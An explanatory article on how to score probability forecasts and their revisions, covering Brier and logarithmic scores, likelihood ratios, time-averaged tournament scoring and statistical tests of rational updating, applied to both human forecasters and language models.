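# Judging how well AI systems revise their predictions as evidence arrives

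## What it means to revise a forecast well

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 25% chance that a president leaves office by May. Many questions stay open for weeks or months while news arrives, so a careful forecaster keeps revising the probability. Psychologists and economists have studied how people do this. Researchers now also study whether large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, change their probabilities in the right direction and by the right amount when new evidence comes in.

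A *forecast stream* is the series of probabilities that one forecaster gives for one question. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with the question of whether Bashar al-Assad would cease to be president of Syria by May 1, 2020. An imaginary forecaster starts at 25%, later enters 25% again, goes up to 45% and then drops to 9%. The stream ends at *resolution*, when the answer becomes known and someone can score the forecasts. Assad was still in office on that date, so the 9% forecast scores better than the 45% one. But if the news that week really did make his fall likelier, 45% could have been the right number at the time, and a rival who stayed at 9% throughout would have scored better despite ignoring good evidence. A score on a single forecast cannot distinguish a justified revision from a mistake, because it takes into account neither the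 previous forecast nor the evidence. Averaging daily scores over the life of the question includes the rest of the stream, but still not the evidence.

A model can make accurate forecasts and still revise them poorly. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, showed models a series of biological findings and asked after each one how likely a related hypothesis was to hold up. One model they had trained for the task gave the most accurate probabilities of any they tested, but its revisions were, on average, more than twice as large as the outcomes justified.

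### Degrees of belief and how to score them

The Syria question comes up only once, so its 25% cannot be a frequency in any simple sense. People usually interpret it as a degree of belief, or *credence*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* ties credences to betting: someone with a credence of 0.8 in an event should be willing to pay $80 for a ticket worth $100 if the event happens and nothing otherwise.

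The standard way to score a credence is the *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 always gets 0.25. Brier added up the squared differences for every possible answer, both "rain" and "no rain", which doubles the score for a yes-or-no question and gives a scale from 0 to 2. Atanasov and colleagues use the doubled version and Igoe and colleagues use the single one, so scores from different studies cannot be compared without checking the scale.

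The score has a property that matters for revision: nobody can expect to improve it by stating a probability other than the one they hold. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is $q$ and states $p$. The score that the forecaster should expect is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The last term does not depend on the forecast, and the term before it is smallest when $p = q$. Brier remarked that a forecaster who gives only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself".

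*Calibration* is a different test, which checks whether stated probabilities match how often events happen. For a well-calibrated forecaster, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance occur. Brier recommended checking this, but warned that good calibration does not make forecasts useful. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days. The first forecaster never revises anything, so calibration alone is not evidence of good updating.

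### How far evidence should move a forecast

Bayes' rule gives the size of the correct step. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Turing, in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015), a code-breaking paper from the Second World War that stayed secret for decades, called this version the factor principle:

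$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{probability of the evidence if the event will happen}}{\text{probability of the evidence if it will not}}.$$

The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose the forecast is 0.4, which is odds of 2 to 3, and a report arrives that is six times more likely to appear if the event is going to happen than if it is not. Multiplying 2/3 by 6 gives odds of 4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.8. A report that was about as likely to appear either way has a ratio near 1 and should barely change the forecast, however dramatic the report is.

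Multiplying gets tedious when evidence keeps arriving, so Turing added logarithms instead. He measured evidence in *decibans*, calculated as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 6 is about 7.8 decibans. The forecast of 0.4 is −1.8 decibans when its odds are converted the same way, and adding 7.8 gives 6.0, which is odds of 4 to 1 again. The statistician I. J. Good, who worked with Turing during the war, called the added quantity the *weight of evidence*. One deciban moves an even chance to roughly 56%, and in *Weight of Evidence* Good judged this to be about the smallest amount of evidence that human judgment can perceive.

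In Turing's example, the question is whether a man died of heart failure, which accounts for one death in five in his invented statistics. The man died in bed (4.3 decibans in favour), his father died of heart failure (3.8) and his bedroom was on the ground floor (10), for a total of 18.1. The starting odds of 1 to 4 subtract 6, which leaves 12.1 decibans, or odds of about 16 to 1. Adding the scores is valid only if the three facts are independent, both among men who died of heart failure and among men who did not. News reports often aren't independent. If five articles repeat one agency report, a forecaster who counts them as five pieces of evidence instead of one will revise the forecast much too far.

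Weights of evidence also show why percentage points are a poor measure of revision. Starting from 0.1, a likelihood ratio of 6 moves a forecast to 0.4. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength moves it to 0.8, and a third to 0.96. The steps are 30, 40 and 16 points, although the evidence was equally strong each time. I. J. Good made the same objection by comparing a shift from 1/2 to 3/4 with one from 3/4 to 1. Both shifts are a quarter, but only the second needs evidence strong enough for certainty.

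Revision has three common faults. *Underreaction* is moving in the right direction but less than the evidence warrants, and *overreaction* is moving more than it warrants. A *stale forecast* is one that didn't move when the evidence should have changed it. The table shows each fault for the forecaster who starts at 0.4 and then sees the report with a likelihood ratio of 6. The expected score assumes that 0.8 is the right probability.

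| Response | New forecast | Weight given to the report | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it does not | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stale | 0.40 | 0 decibans | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Underreaction | 0.60 | 3.5 decibans | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Correct | 0.80 | 7.8 decibans | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Overreaction | 0.95 | 14.5 decibans | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.1825 |

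*Jitter* is movement in a forecast that no new evidence caused, such as a drift from 0.40 to 0.47 on a day when nothing happened, so it does not fit in the table. A forecaster who follows Bayes' rule cannot expect in advance that their forecast will end up higher or lower than it is now. Statisticians call this constraint the martingale property.

### What to compare an update with

The example gave the likelihood ratio, but real news does not come with one. Anyone grading an update therefore needs a reference standard, and researchers have used three: the outcome, the mathematically correct answer and a human crowd.

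The outcome does not depend on anyone's opinion of the evidence, but it is nearly useless for judging a single update. In the table, the correct forecaster moves from 0.4 to 0.8 and, one time in five, gets a far worse score for having moved. The overreacting forecaster beats the correct one whenever the event happens, which is four times in five. The correct forecaster does better on average, but by so little that it would take more than a hundred independent updates of this kind for its lead to reach two standard errors above zero. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) describes the same problem with models that classify proteins in an invented world. A model that jumps to one hypothesis after a single experiment beats the ideal reasoner on runs where that hypothesis is right, and its wrong jumps put it behind only over many runs.

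An experimenter who knows exactly how the evidence arises can properly grade a single update, because Bayes' rule then gives the correct new probability, the *posterior*. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) does this with a coin of unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely at the start, then after $t$ flips with $h$ heads the correct probability of heads on the next flip is $(1+h)/(2+t)$. Seven heads in ten flips give 0.67, and one more head should move that to 0.69. A model that jumps to 0.8 has overreacted, even if the next flip is heads.

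This precision depends on the starting point, or *prior*. Someone who began as sure of a fair coin as if they had already watched nine heads and nine tails would be right to answer 0.57 after the same ten flips, but would seem to underreact when compared with the formula. Philosophers disagree about whether there is only one correct prior, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Filbry and colleagues avoid the problem by giving every model and the ideal reasoner the same prior. The greater limitation is that such tests need an artificial world. Even in *BayesBench*, nobody can calculate an exact posterior for two of the four settings (disputes posted on Reddit and patients describing their symptoms). There the researchers use weaker checks, such as whether a verdict stays the same when the poster tells the same facts in a more defensive tone.

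Evaluators can also compute the reference from the model's own numbers, by asking for its prior and likelihoods and applying Bayes' theorem. This tests *coherence*, or whether the model's probabilities are consistent with each other, but a coherent model can still be wrong about the world. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports the correlation between the updates that Bayes' theorem predicts and those that models make. A high correlation does not rule out underreaction, because a model that always moved exactly half as far as it should would have a perfect correlation.

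In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) judge models' updates on real news against those of human forecasters. They take questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that drew at least 100 individual forecasts, pair them with news articles, and compare the change in a model's probability with the change in the crowd's. They argue that grading an update against the final outcome expects the model to foresee that outcome and penalizes it for uncertainty that was reasonable at the time. This objection is fair for single updates, as the table shows, but weaker for large collections of them, because luck averages out.

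The crowd may react too slowly or too strongly, and a model that reacted better would score worse for it. The crowd may also have moved for some reason other than the article paired with its change, because Yuan and colleagues infer from a new comment on the site that something has happened, then search the preceding week for the article that best matches the comment. They also measure changes in probability, so a model that starts from a different forecast can weigh the article exactly as the crowd does and still appear to disagree. For example, evidence that moves a crowd from 0.4 to 0.8 should move a model that starts at 0.8 only to 0.96. Agreement with the crowd is therefore decent evidence that a model moved in a sensible direction, but much weaker evidence that it moved by the right amount.

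### What counts as a language model's belief

All of this assumes that there is a belief to measure. Atanasov and colleagues call people's forecasts "a reasonable proxy for beliefs", partly because the Brier score gives forecasters a reason to be honest. A language model's belief can similarly mean the probability that it states, or that a researcher reads from its outputs, without any claim about inner states. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) supports this caution on philosophical grounds, arguing that a model can match the correct posterior in controlled tasks, but that this does not settle how it came to understand anything.

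Researchers commonly get a probability from a language model either by asking for it or by reading the probabilities the model assigns to possible next *tokens* (words or word fragments). Samanta and colleagues used the second method, giving the model a multiple-choice question and reading the probabilities of the answer letters. They rotated the options to cancel out any preference for a particular letter. Yuan and colleagues tried both methods, with a less direct token method that averages the probabilities of all the tokens in the model's answer, and found neither clearly better. Their stated probabilities were on a scale from 1 to 10, which is too coarse to show a revision of three or four percentage points.

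It is unclear in each case how well a single stated probability sums up a model's behaviour. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compares a single stated probability with a belief inferred from many of the model's responses. The stated probability recovered over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive performance for the best models, but was a much poorer summary for weak models. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites Herrmann and Levinstein's stricter view that ascribing a belief to a model should depend on accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, rather than on one verbal report.

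Coherence is the easiest of these to test. A forecaster who gives an event a probability of 0.75 and its opposite 0.30 should be willing to pay 75 dollars for a ticket that pays 100 dollars if the event happens, and 30 dollars for a ticket that pays 100 dollars if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the forecaster loses 5 dollars whatever happens. Filbry and colleagues look for such guaranteed losses in models' answers to related questions, both within one conversation and across separate ones. Incoherence across conversations makes revision harder to study, because a model's answers may differ even when it has seen no new evidence.

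## Scoring a forecast over the whole life of a question

A forecast stream may contain dozens of probabilities for a question with only one outcome. The usual way to grade the stream is to score the forecast in effect each day against that outcome and average the scores, which gives a *time-averaged score*. The Good Judgment Project, a research team, scored its forecasters this way in a tournament sponsored from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community.

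### The Good Judgment Project's rules

Each season of the tournament lasted nine or ten months and had more than 100 questions, and forecasters could change their answers at any time. According to Atanasov and colleagues, after a question closed, the project calculated a Brier score for each day, on the doubled scale from 0 to 2. If a forecaster entered nothing on a given day, the previous forecast carried over. Someone who forecast 25% on Monday and next updated on Friday would therefore get the score for 25% four times. This rule penalizes forecasters for leaving outdated forecasts in place.

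Before a person's first forecast on a question, there is nothing to carry over, so the project filled in, or *imputed*, the average score of the people in the same experimental group who were forecasting that question. Someone who skipped a question got the group's average for all of it. The researchers wanted forecasters to choose questions where they expected to beat the average, and to update whenever they saw a way to improve. They explained the scoring at the start of each season but paid nothing for accuracy. Anyone who forecast at least 25 questions got a gift certificate. A good score could earn a place on a leaderboard of fifty names and, for the top 2%, an invitation to join a team of "superforecasters" the next season.

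Forecasters chose their own questions, so a raw average would favor anyone who chose easy ones. To correct for this, the researchers converted each person's average on a question into a *z-score*, the number of standard deviations between that average and the mean for that question. They then averaged each person's z-scores across questions.

### What a bad day costs

Take a question that stays open for ten days and resolves Yes. The right probability is 0.4 for the first four days, and on day 5 evidence arrives that warrants moving to 0.8. A forecaster who moves at once scores 0.36 on each of the first four days and 0.04 on each of the other six (on the single Brier scale, from 0 to 1):

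$$\frac{4 \times 0.36 + 6 \times 0.04}{10} = 0.168.$$

The table compares this forecaster with four others. The jittery one alternates daily between 0.1 too high and 0.1 too low. The last column gives each forecaster's expected average loss compared with the prompt updater's, if the right probabilities are 0.4 and then 0.8.

| Forecaster | Average score if Yes | Average score if No | Expected loss |
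|---|---|---|---|
| Moves to 0.8 on day 5 | 0.168 | 0.448 | 0 |
| Jitters by 0.1 around the right value | 0.178 | 0.458 | 0.010 |
| Moves to 0.95 on day 5 | 0.146 | 0.606 | 0.014 |
| Moves to 0.8 on day 8 | 0.264 | 0.304 | 0.048 |
| Never moves from 0.4 | 0.360 | 0.160 | 0.096 |

The expected losses follow from the earlier formula for the expected Brier score: on a day when the right probability is $p$, reporting $r$ instead costs $(r-p)^2$. Over $T$ days the expected loss is the mean of these squared errors:

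$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(r_t-p_t)^2.$$

Jitter of 0.1 adds a Brier penalty of 0.01 a day. Being stale by 0.4 adds 0.16 a day, so six such days out of ten add 0.096 to the ten-day average. Because the score squares errors, an error four times as large is penalized sixteen times as much. A time-averaged Brier score is therefore poor at detecting jitter, although jitter can harm a person who acts on the forecast much more than the score suggests.

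The stubborn forecaster lost 0.192, twice the expected amount. From day 5 onwards, staying at 0.4 adds 0.32 a day to the loss if the answer is Yes and reduces it by 0.48 a day if the answer is No. Weighting these by their probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2, gives an expected loss of 0.16 a day. A single question has only one answer, and here it was Yes, which makes stubbornness look worse than it was. The jittery forecaster loses 0.010 with either answer, because its swings up and down balance.

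Averaging over days does not remove this luck, because all ten daily scores depend on the same outcome. The forecaster who overreacted by moving to 0.95 had the best score in the table, and would still have had it after a hundred days.

ForecastBench (2025) provides some evidence of how much accuracy is lost on real questions when forecasts are out of date. This benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute compares language models' forecasts with people's, and half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum analysis of the benchmark's data, compared the market price on the day forecasts were due with the price ten days earlier for 3,175 resolved questions. The later price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the earlier one 0.0843. If the later price was about right, being ten days out of date added 0.0076 to the score on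 average. That corresponds to a typical error of about nine percentage points, and is less than the penalty for jittering by ten. But about half of the benchmark's market questions had a price within five points of 0 or 100%, where little usually happens, so a forecaster who ignores the news will often lose little accuracy and occasionally lose a lot.

Squared errors also give little weight to failures to revise very low or very high probabilities. Suppose evidence should have moved a forecast from 5% to 1%. That revision takes 7.2 decibans of evidence, nearly as much as the 7.8 needed to move from 40% to 80%, yet the penalty for ignoring it is 0.0016 a day instead of 0.16. Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, partly because it is more sensitive in this range. Its *Baseline score* for a yes-or-no question is $100 \times (1+\log_2 p)$, where $p$ is the probability given to the correct answer,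 so 50% scores 0 and certainty scores 100. On this scale, failing to move from 40% to 80% loses about 48 points a day and failing to move from 5% to 1% loses about 4, a ratio of 13 to 1, compared with 100 to 1 under the Brier score.

### Days without a forecast

A sixth forecaster might ignore the ten-day question until day 5 and then enter 0.8. If the average covers only the days with a forecast, this person scores 0.04 and beats the prompt updater's 0.168, despite having made no forecast during the uncertain part. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Individual foresight* that most published research on forecasting tournaments used a plain Brier score with this flaw.

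The Good Judgment Project's imputation mostly fixes this problem. If the rest of the group forecast 0.4 for the first four days, the latecomer gets a score of 0.36 for each of those days and finishes with the same score as the prompt updater. Schuler and colleagues object that waiting can still be an advantage. A forecaster who knows less than the group at first can take the group's average score until they know more, and that average tends to improve as information comes in. Their simplest alternative gives absent forecasters the score for a 50% forecast. Forecasters then can't benefit from the group's score while they wait, but they gain very little by forecasting early when the evidence is thin. Someone who correctly forecasts 0.4 expects a score of 0.24 a day, compared with 0.25 for someone who makes no forecast.

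Schuler and colleagues prefer to give later days more weight. In their linear version, day 10 counts ten times as much as day 1. This would change the prompt updater's score to 0.098 and leave the stubborn forecaster's at 0.360. They reason that forecasting gets easier with time, so a late mistake is less excusable than an early one, and that someone who starts out right and ends up wrong was probably lucky at the start.

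The evidence for the extra weighting is thin. In the researchers' simulated tournaments, the weighted scores tracked forecasters' true skill more consistently than the unweighted ones. But the researchers had assumed that skilled forecasters delay less, revise more and are less noisy. When they removed the links between these traits, the advantage disappeared. They also applied the scores to the Good Judgment Project's data, with 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions. The linear weighting and the simple 50% rule agreed almost completely on who was better (an association of 0.99, where 1 would be complete agreement). The plain Brier score had an association of only 0.63 to 0.69 with the scores that deal with missing days. So how a score treats missing days matters far more than how it weights the days. This treatment can also change what a study finds. Training and teamwork improved the plain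 Brier score but had no clear effect on the others.

### Choosing which questions to answer

Comparing people only with others on the same question removes most of the advantage of picking easy questions, but not the advantage of picking questions with weak competition. Averages can also reward luck when people have answered few questions. When Metaculus tried ranking its users by their average performance relative to others, the winners had answered fewer than five questions and got very lucky. When it required 30 questions, the winners had answered between 30 and 40. The site settled on adding imaginary questions with a score of zero until everyone has at least 40. It acknowledges that ranking by average can still discourage people from answering questions where they expect to do worse than usual.

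A less obvious defect of z-scores is that they can reward forecasters for misstating their beliefs. Suppose that half of a large crowd says 10% and half says 30%. If the event happens, their Brier scores will be 0.81 and 0.49, with a standard deviation of 0.16. If it doesn't, they will be 0.01 and 0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.04. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore makes the same squared error count four times as much when the event doesn't happen. A forecaster who believes 20% would get the best expected z-score by stating about 6%, so a platform that paid by z-score would reward overreaction. Researchers who standardise old data can't influence the forecasts, but they will still give slightly too high a rank to people who exaggerate the crowd's view.

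### Early endings and easy endings

Many questions can resolve early in only one way. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?", which can resolve Yes at any time but No only in 2030. If scores are averaged over just the days until resolution, an early Yes gives the few forecasts made by then far more weight than they would have had after a No, so forecasters can expect a better score by reporting probabilities they don't believe.

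A two-day question shows the effect. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening at the end of the first day and no chance after that. The first day's forecast is the whole score if the event happens, but only half the score if it doesn't. Because that forecast counts twice as much when the event happens, someone who believes 30% gets the best expected score by stating 46%. On long questions, the best strategy would be to start far too high and come down later, and a researcher who studied these forecasts would mistake this strategy for a failure to update well.

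Metaculus prevents this by always averaging over the question's scheduled life and scoring the time after an early resolution as zero, so the outcome can't change how much each day counts. The drawback is that people who correctly predicted an event that happened early get a surprisingly small score.

A question can also become too easy in its last days. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which reports on the forecasting benchmark Prophet Arena, notes that the same event may be highly uncertain a week ahead and almost settled a few hours before resolution. It therefore leaves out forecasts made in the final three hours, when access to live information matters more than reasoning. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), where language models forecast events in a simulated world, found a very large gap between questions about the present and questions about the future. All nine selected models had Brier scores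 below 0.032 on questions about the world's present state. On questions about its future, their averages ran from 0.220 to 0.313, and a constant forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

If the ten-day question stayed open for another ten days after its answer was obvious, the gap between the prompt updater and the jittery forecaster would shrink from 0.010 to about 0.005, while the one who never updated would fall further behind. A later American tournament dealt with this by standardising the scores separately for each day of each question, as *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) explains. Easy days then no longer dilute the result, but they can distort it, because when nearly everyone says 99%, the standard deviation is so small that a forecaster who says 95% may get a very poor score.

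### Credit for checking

A time-averaged score measures both how good a forecaster's judgment is and how often they use it. Two people with identical judgment will get different scores if one reads the news every morning and the other once a month. The difference reflects that the more frequent reader is a better source of up-to-date forecasts, but it doesn't measure how well either of them weighs evidence.

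A forecaster can earn some of the credit for updating without any news. Suppose an event has a 40% chance of happening at some point in the next 100 days, with the same risk every day. If it hasn't happened after 50 days, the chance that it will happen before the deadline is 23%. If it still hasn't happened with ten days left, the chance is 5%. By then, a forecaster who left the forecast at 40% is losing 0.12 a day relative to one who lowered it on schedule. An automated system can make these reductions for thousands of questions without reading anything about them.

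Metaculus concedes that a user may score badly "because they didn't have time to update". It still uses time-averaged scores because it aims to give the public accurate forecasts in real time, and these scores encourage people to keep their forecasts current. For researchers who want to study judgment, it is a nuisance that the scores also depend on how much time people have to update.

### Scoring at fixed moments

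The obvious way to stop rewarding attention is to score everyone's forecast at the same moment. Metaculus does this with a *spot score* version of each of its scores, which normally uses the forecast that stands when the site first reveals the community's combined prediction. Metaculus has also suggested a ranking based on forecasts at 10% of a question's lifetime, which would give people time to think without requiring them to return.

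ForecastBench collects forecasts on fixed dates. It issues 500 questions every two weeks. Half are market questions, and a computer generates the other half from data series, such as whether a measure of expected inflation will have risen in a year. A model gives one probability for each market question. For each data-series question, it gives up to eight on the same day, for dates between a week and ten years ahead. Lead time is therefore known exactly, and nobody gains by checking more often.

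However, ForecastBench hardly measures revision. Eight probabilities for eight different dates are separate forecasts, not one forecast that changes as evidence comes in. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) describes a newer benchmark with the same limitation, which asks AI agents for one forecast per question as of a past date and allows them only information published before that date. Asking the same question again on several fixed dates, and scoring each date separately, would keep the advantages and show how the forecasts change.

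Scores at fixed lead times also take a long time to collect. A ten-year forecast made in 2025 cannot be scored against the outcome until 2035, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that the benchmark's resolved questions lean towards the shortest lead times. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the argument, but any new benchmark will have this problem. Until the answer to a market question is known, ForecastBench scores predictions against the current crowd forecast, so a model that disagrees with the crowd looks wrong even if it is right.

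### Scoring against other forecasters

The other way to allow for difficulty is to subtract other forecasters' scores. Metaculus' *Peer score* is the average difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and everyone else's, multiplied by 100. If only two people are forecasting on a given day, one at 0.8 and the other at 0.4, the first gets +69 and the second −69 when the event happens. If 0.8 is the right probability, the first can expect to gain about 33 points a day. A day on which everyone forecasts 99% adds nothing to anyone's score, so easy final days don't distort the results. Because the Peer score subtracts without dividing, it doesn't reward exaggeration as the z-score does. It still rewards checking for new evidence, since a forecaster who leaves an outdated forecast at 0.4 loses points to those who keep theirs current.

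ForecastBench subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty instead. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{Brier score} - \text{difficulty of the question} + \text{average difficulty}.$$

Dominus found in ForecastBench's code that the main leaderboard measures a market question's difficulty by the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. Adjusting scores for difficulty lets ForecastBench compare forecasters who answered different questions, which it needs to do because its superforecasters answered only once, in July 2024. ForecastBench's organisers warn in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that this comparison grows less reliable with time.

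Since March 2026 the leaderboard has shown the result as a *Brier Index*, which is 100 times one minus the square root of the average score. A forecaster who always says 50% gets 50, and a perfect one gets 100. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced the index in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* and said that forecasters could maximise it only by being honest. A reader pointed out that this is wrong, and the institute agreed. For a single question the index depends on the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, so someone who believes 70% would expect 58 points for saying so and 70 points for claiming certainty. This doesn't affect the ranking, because the institute averages the Brier scores before taking the square root. Calculating the index for each day and then averaging would reward overreaction.

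Relative scores can also change when the forecasts don't. Dominus shows that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their predictions were two years old. The index fell because the average difficulty in the formula had gone up as new questions resolved.

Copying is a more serious problem for anyone judging revision. Metaculus says its community prediction is better than most individual forecasters, so a user could do reasonably well by repeating it. Metaculus therefore hides the prediction for an initial period on many tournament questions, and sometimes gives extra weight to forecasts from that period. ForecastBench, by contrast, shows entrants on its main leaderboard a market price from ten days before the deadline. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found that the forecasts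 of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. Copying is a strong strategy by the standards of the field. Of the 527 entries Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

On a platform with time-averaged scores, a program could score as well as the market by looking up the market price every hour and submitting it as its forecast. Its forecasts would move promptly when news broke, and by about the right amount, but the market's traders would have done all the weighing of evidence.

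## Statistical tests for forecasts that move too much or too little

Scores compare each forecast with the outcome. Economists have also developed tests that check whether a rational forecaster could plausibly have made the changes between forecasts. These tests don't require knowing what the evidence was or how strong, which makes them useful for real news. But they need many forecast streams, and some poor forecasters pass them.

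### The martingale property

All of these tests rely on the *martingale property*: a rational forecaster's expected next probability equals the current one. The ten-day question shows why. Its right probability was 0.4 until day 5, when evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6 raised it to 0.8. Suppose this evidence was a report that was certain to appear on day 5 if the event was going to happen, and had a one-in-six chance of appearing if it was not. On day 4, the chance that the report would appear was

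$$0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times \tfrac{1}{6} = 0.5.$$

If the report appeared, the forecast should go to 0.8. If it didn't, the event was not going to happen, so the forecast should go to 0. The average of 0.8 and 0 is 0.4, which was already the forecast.

The same is true of any kind of evidence. If each possible new forecast is weighted by the chance of seeing the evidence $e$ that leads to it, the sum is the current forecast:

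$$\sum_e P(e)\,P(\text{event}\mid e)=\sum_e P(\text{event and }e)=P(\text{event}).$$

A forecaster who expects to be at 0.5 next week, on average, should therefore be at 0.5 today.

The rule still holds given anything the forecaster already knows, such as the current forecast or the direction of the last change. If something known today predicts tomorrow's change, the forecaster has failed to use it. The tests differ mainly in which predictor they try. For example, *Martingale Score* (2025) tests whether a language model's current forecast predicts how that forecast will change.

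### Movement and uncertainty reduction

Someone who keeps changing their mind should be learning, and so becoming more certain. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned this idea into a test. They defined the *movement* of a forecast stream as the sum of its squared changes, and the uncertainty of a forecast $p$ as $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0 or 100%. *Uncertainty reduction* is the fall in uncertainty between two points in the stream. They proved that a rational forecaster's expected movement equals their expected uncertainty reduction, whatever kind of evidence they receive.

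The proof takes one line of algebra. When a forecast goes from $p$ to $q$, the movement minus the uncertainty reduction is

$$(q-p)^2-\big[p(1-p)-q(1-q)\big]=(2p-1)(p-q).$$

When a forecast moves from $p$ to $q$, the movement $(p-q)^2$ minus the reduction in uncertainty $p(1-p)-q(1-q)$ equals $(2p-1)(p-q)$. The forecaster already knows $p$, so $2p-1$ is fixed, and the martingale property makes the average of $p-q$ zero. The difference between movement and uncertainty reduction is therefore zero on average, both at each step and over the whole stream. If the final forecast is the outcome itself, 0 or 1, no uncertainty remains, so the expected total movement equals the uncertainty of the first forecast.

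Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two coin tosses and a forecaster who gives the probability of two heads. The forecast starts at 1/4. If the first toss is heads, the forecast rises to 1/2, and the second toss moves it to 1 or 0. If the first toss is tails, the forecast falls to 0 and stays there.

| Tosses | Forecast stream | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, tails | 1/4, 1/2, 0 | 5/16 |
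| Tails, tails | 1/4, 0, 0 | 1/16 |
| Heads, heads | 1/4, 1/2, 1 | 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 1/4, 0, 0 | 1/16 |

The four results are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16. The initial uncertainty is 1/4 × 3/4, which is also 3/16.

The expression $(2p-1)(p-q)$ is positive when a forecast above 50% falls or a forecast below 50% rises, so excess movement means that forecasts tend to come back towards 50%. Overreaction causes this because a forecaster who has gone too far towards certainty will, on average, have to retreat. Underreaction has the opposite effect, so forecasts tend to move further from 50%. The test can't detect errors in revisions that start at exactly 50%, because the expression is then always zero. For example, someone who always went from 0.5 to 0.75, whatever the evidence, would be irrational, but their movement and uncertainty reduction would both be 0.0625.

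The next table applies the measure to the ten-day question and counts the last step to the outcome. It includes a forecaster who moves only halfway, to 0.6. The "this question" column covers the single question that resolved Yes. The averages cover many questions of the same kind. The report never appears in half of them, and there the halfway forecaster goes to 0.2, the stubborn one stays at 0.4 and the others go to 0.

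| Forecaster | Initial uncertainty | Movement on this question | Average movement | Average movement ÷ uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves to 0.8 on day 5 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Moves to 0.8 on day 8 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Never moves from 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Moves halfway, to 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| Moves to 0.95 on day 5 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 1.34 |
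| Jitters by 0.1 around the right value | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 2.12 |

The results on the single question are misleading. The prompt updater seems to move slightly too little, and the forecaster who never moved seems to move too much, because the jump from 0.4 to the outcome counts as movement. The halfway forecaster has the same movement as the prompt updater. The averages distinguish good updating from underreaction, overreaction and jitter, but they also give a perfect result to the forecaster who was three days late and the one who ignored the report.

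### Why one stream proves little

A rational forecaster's movement varies a lot from question to question, so an unusual amount of it may just be luck. Augenblick and Rabin calculated how much movement is enough to reject rationality for a stream that starts at 50% and runs to the outcome. Movement in rational streams of this kind can't be negative and must average 0.25. If more than 5% of them had movement above 5, they alone would push the average above 0.25. An analyst who sees a single stream with movement above 5 can therefore reject rationality with 95% confidence.

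That cutoff is very cautious. Augenblick and Rabin lowered it to 2.69 by limiting how much the movement can vary, and to 2.065 with a more complicated proof. They believe, based on numerical calculations, that the true figure is about 1.31. The jittery forecaster's stream starts at 50% and has a movement of 0.77, so it passes even with the lowest cutoff. It would need another 14 days of the same jitter to exceed 1.31, and another 106 days to exceed 5.

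Nobody knows in advance what pattern real news will follow, so the cutoffs have to be high enough to allow for every possible pattern of evidence. If the evidence were known to be a long series of independent signals, each right three times in four, the cutoff would be only about 0.65 and the jittery stream would fail.

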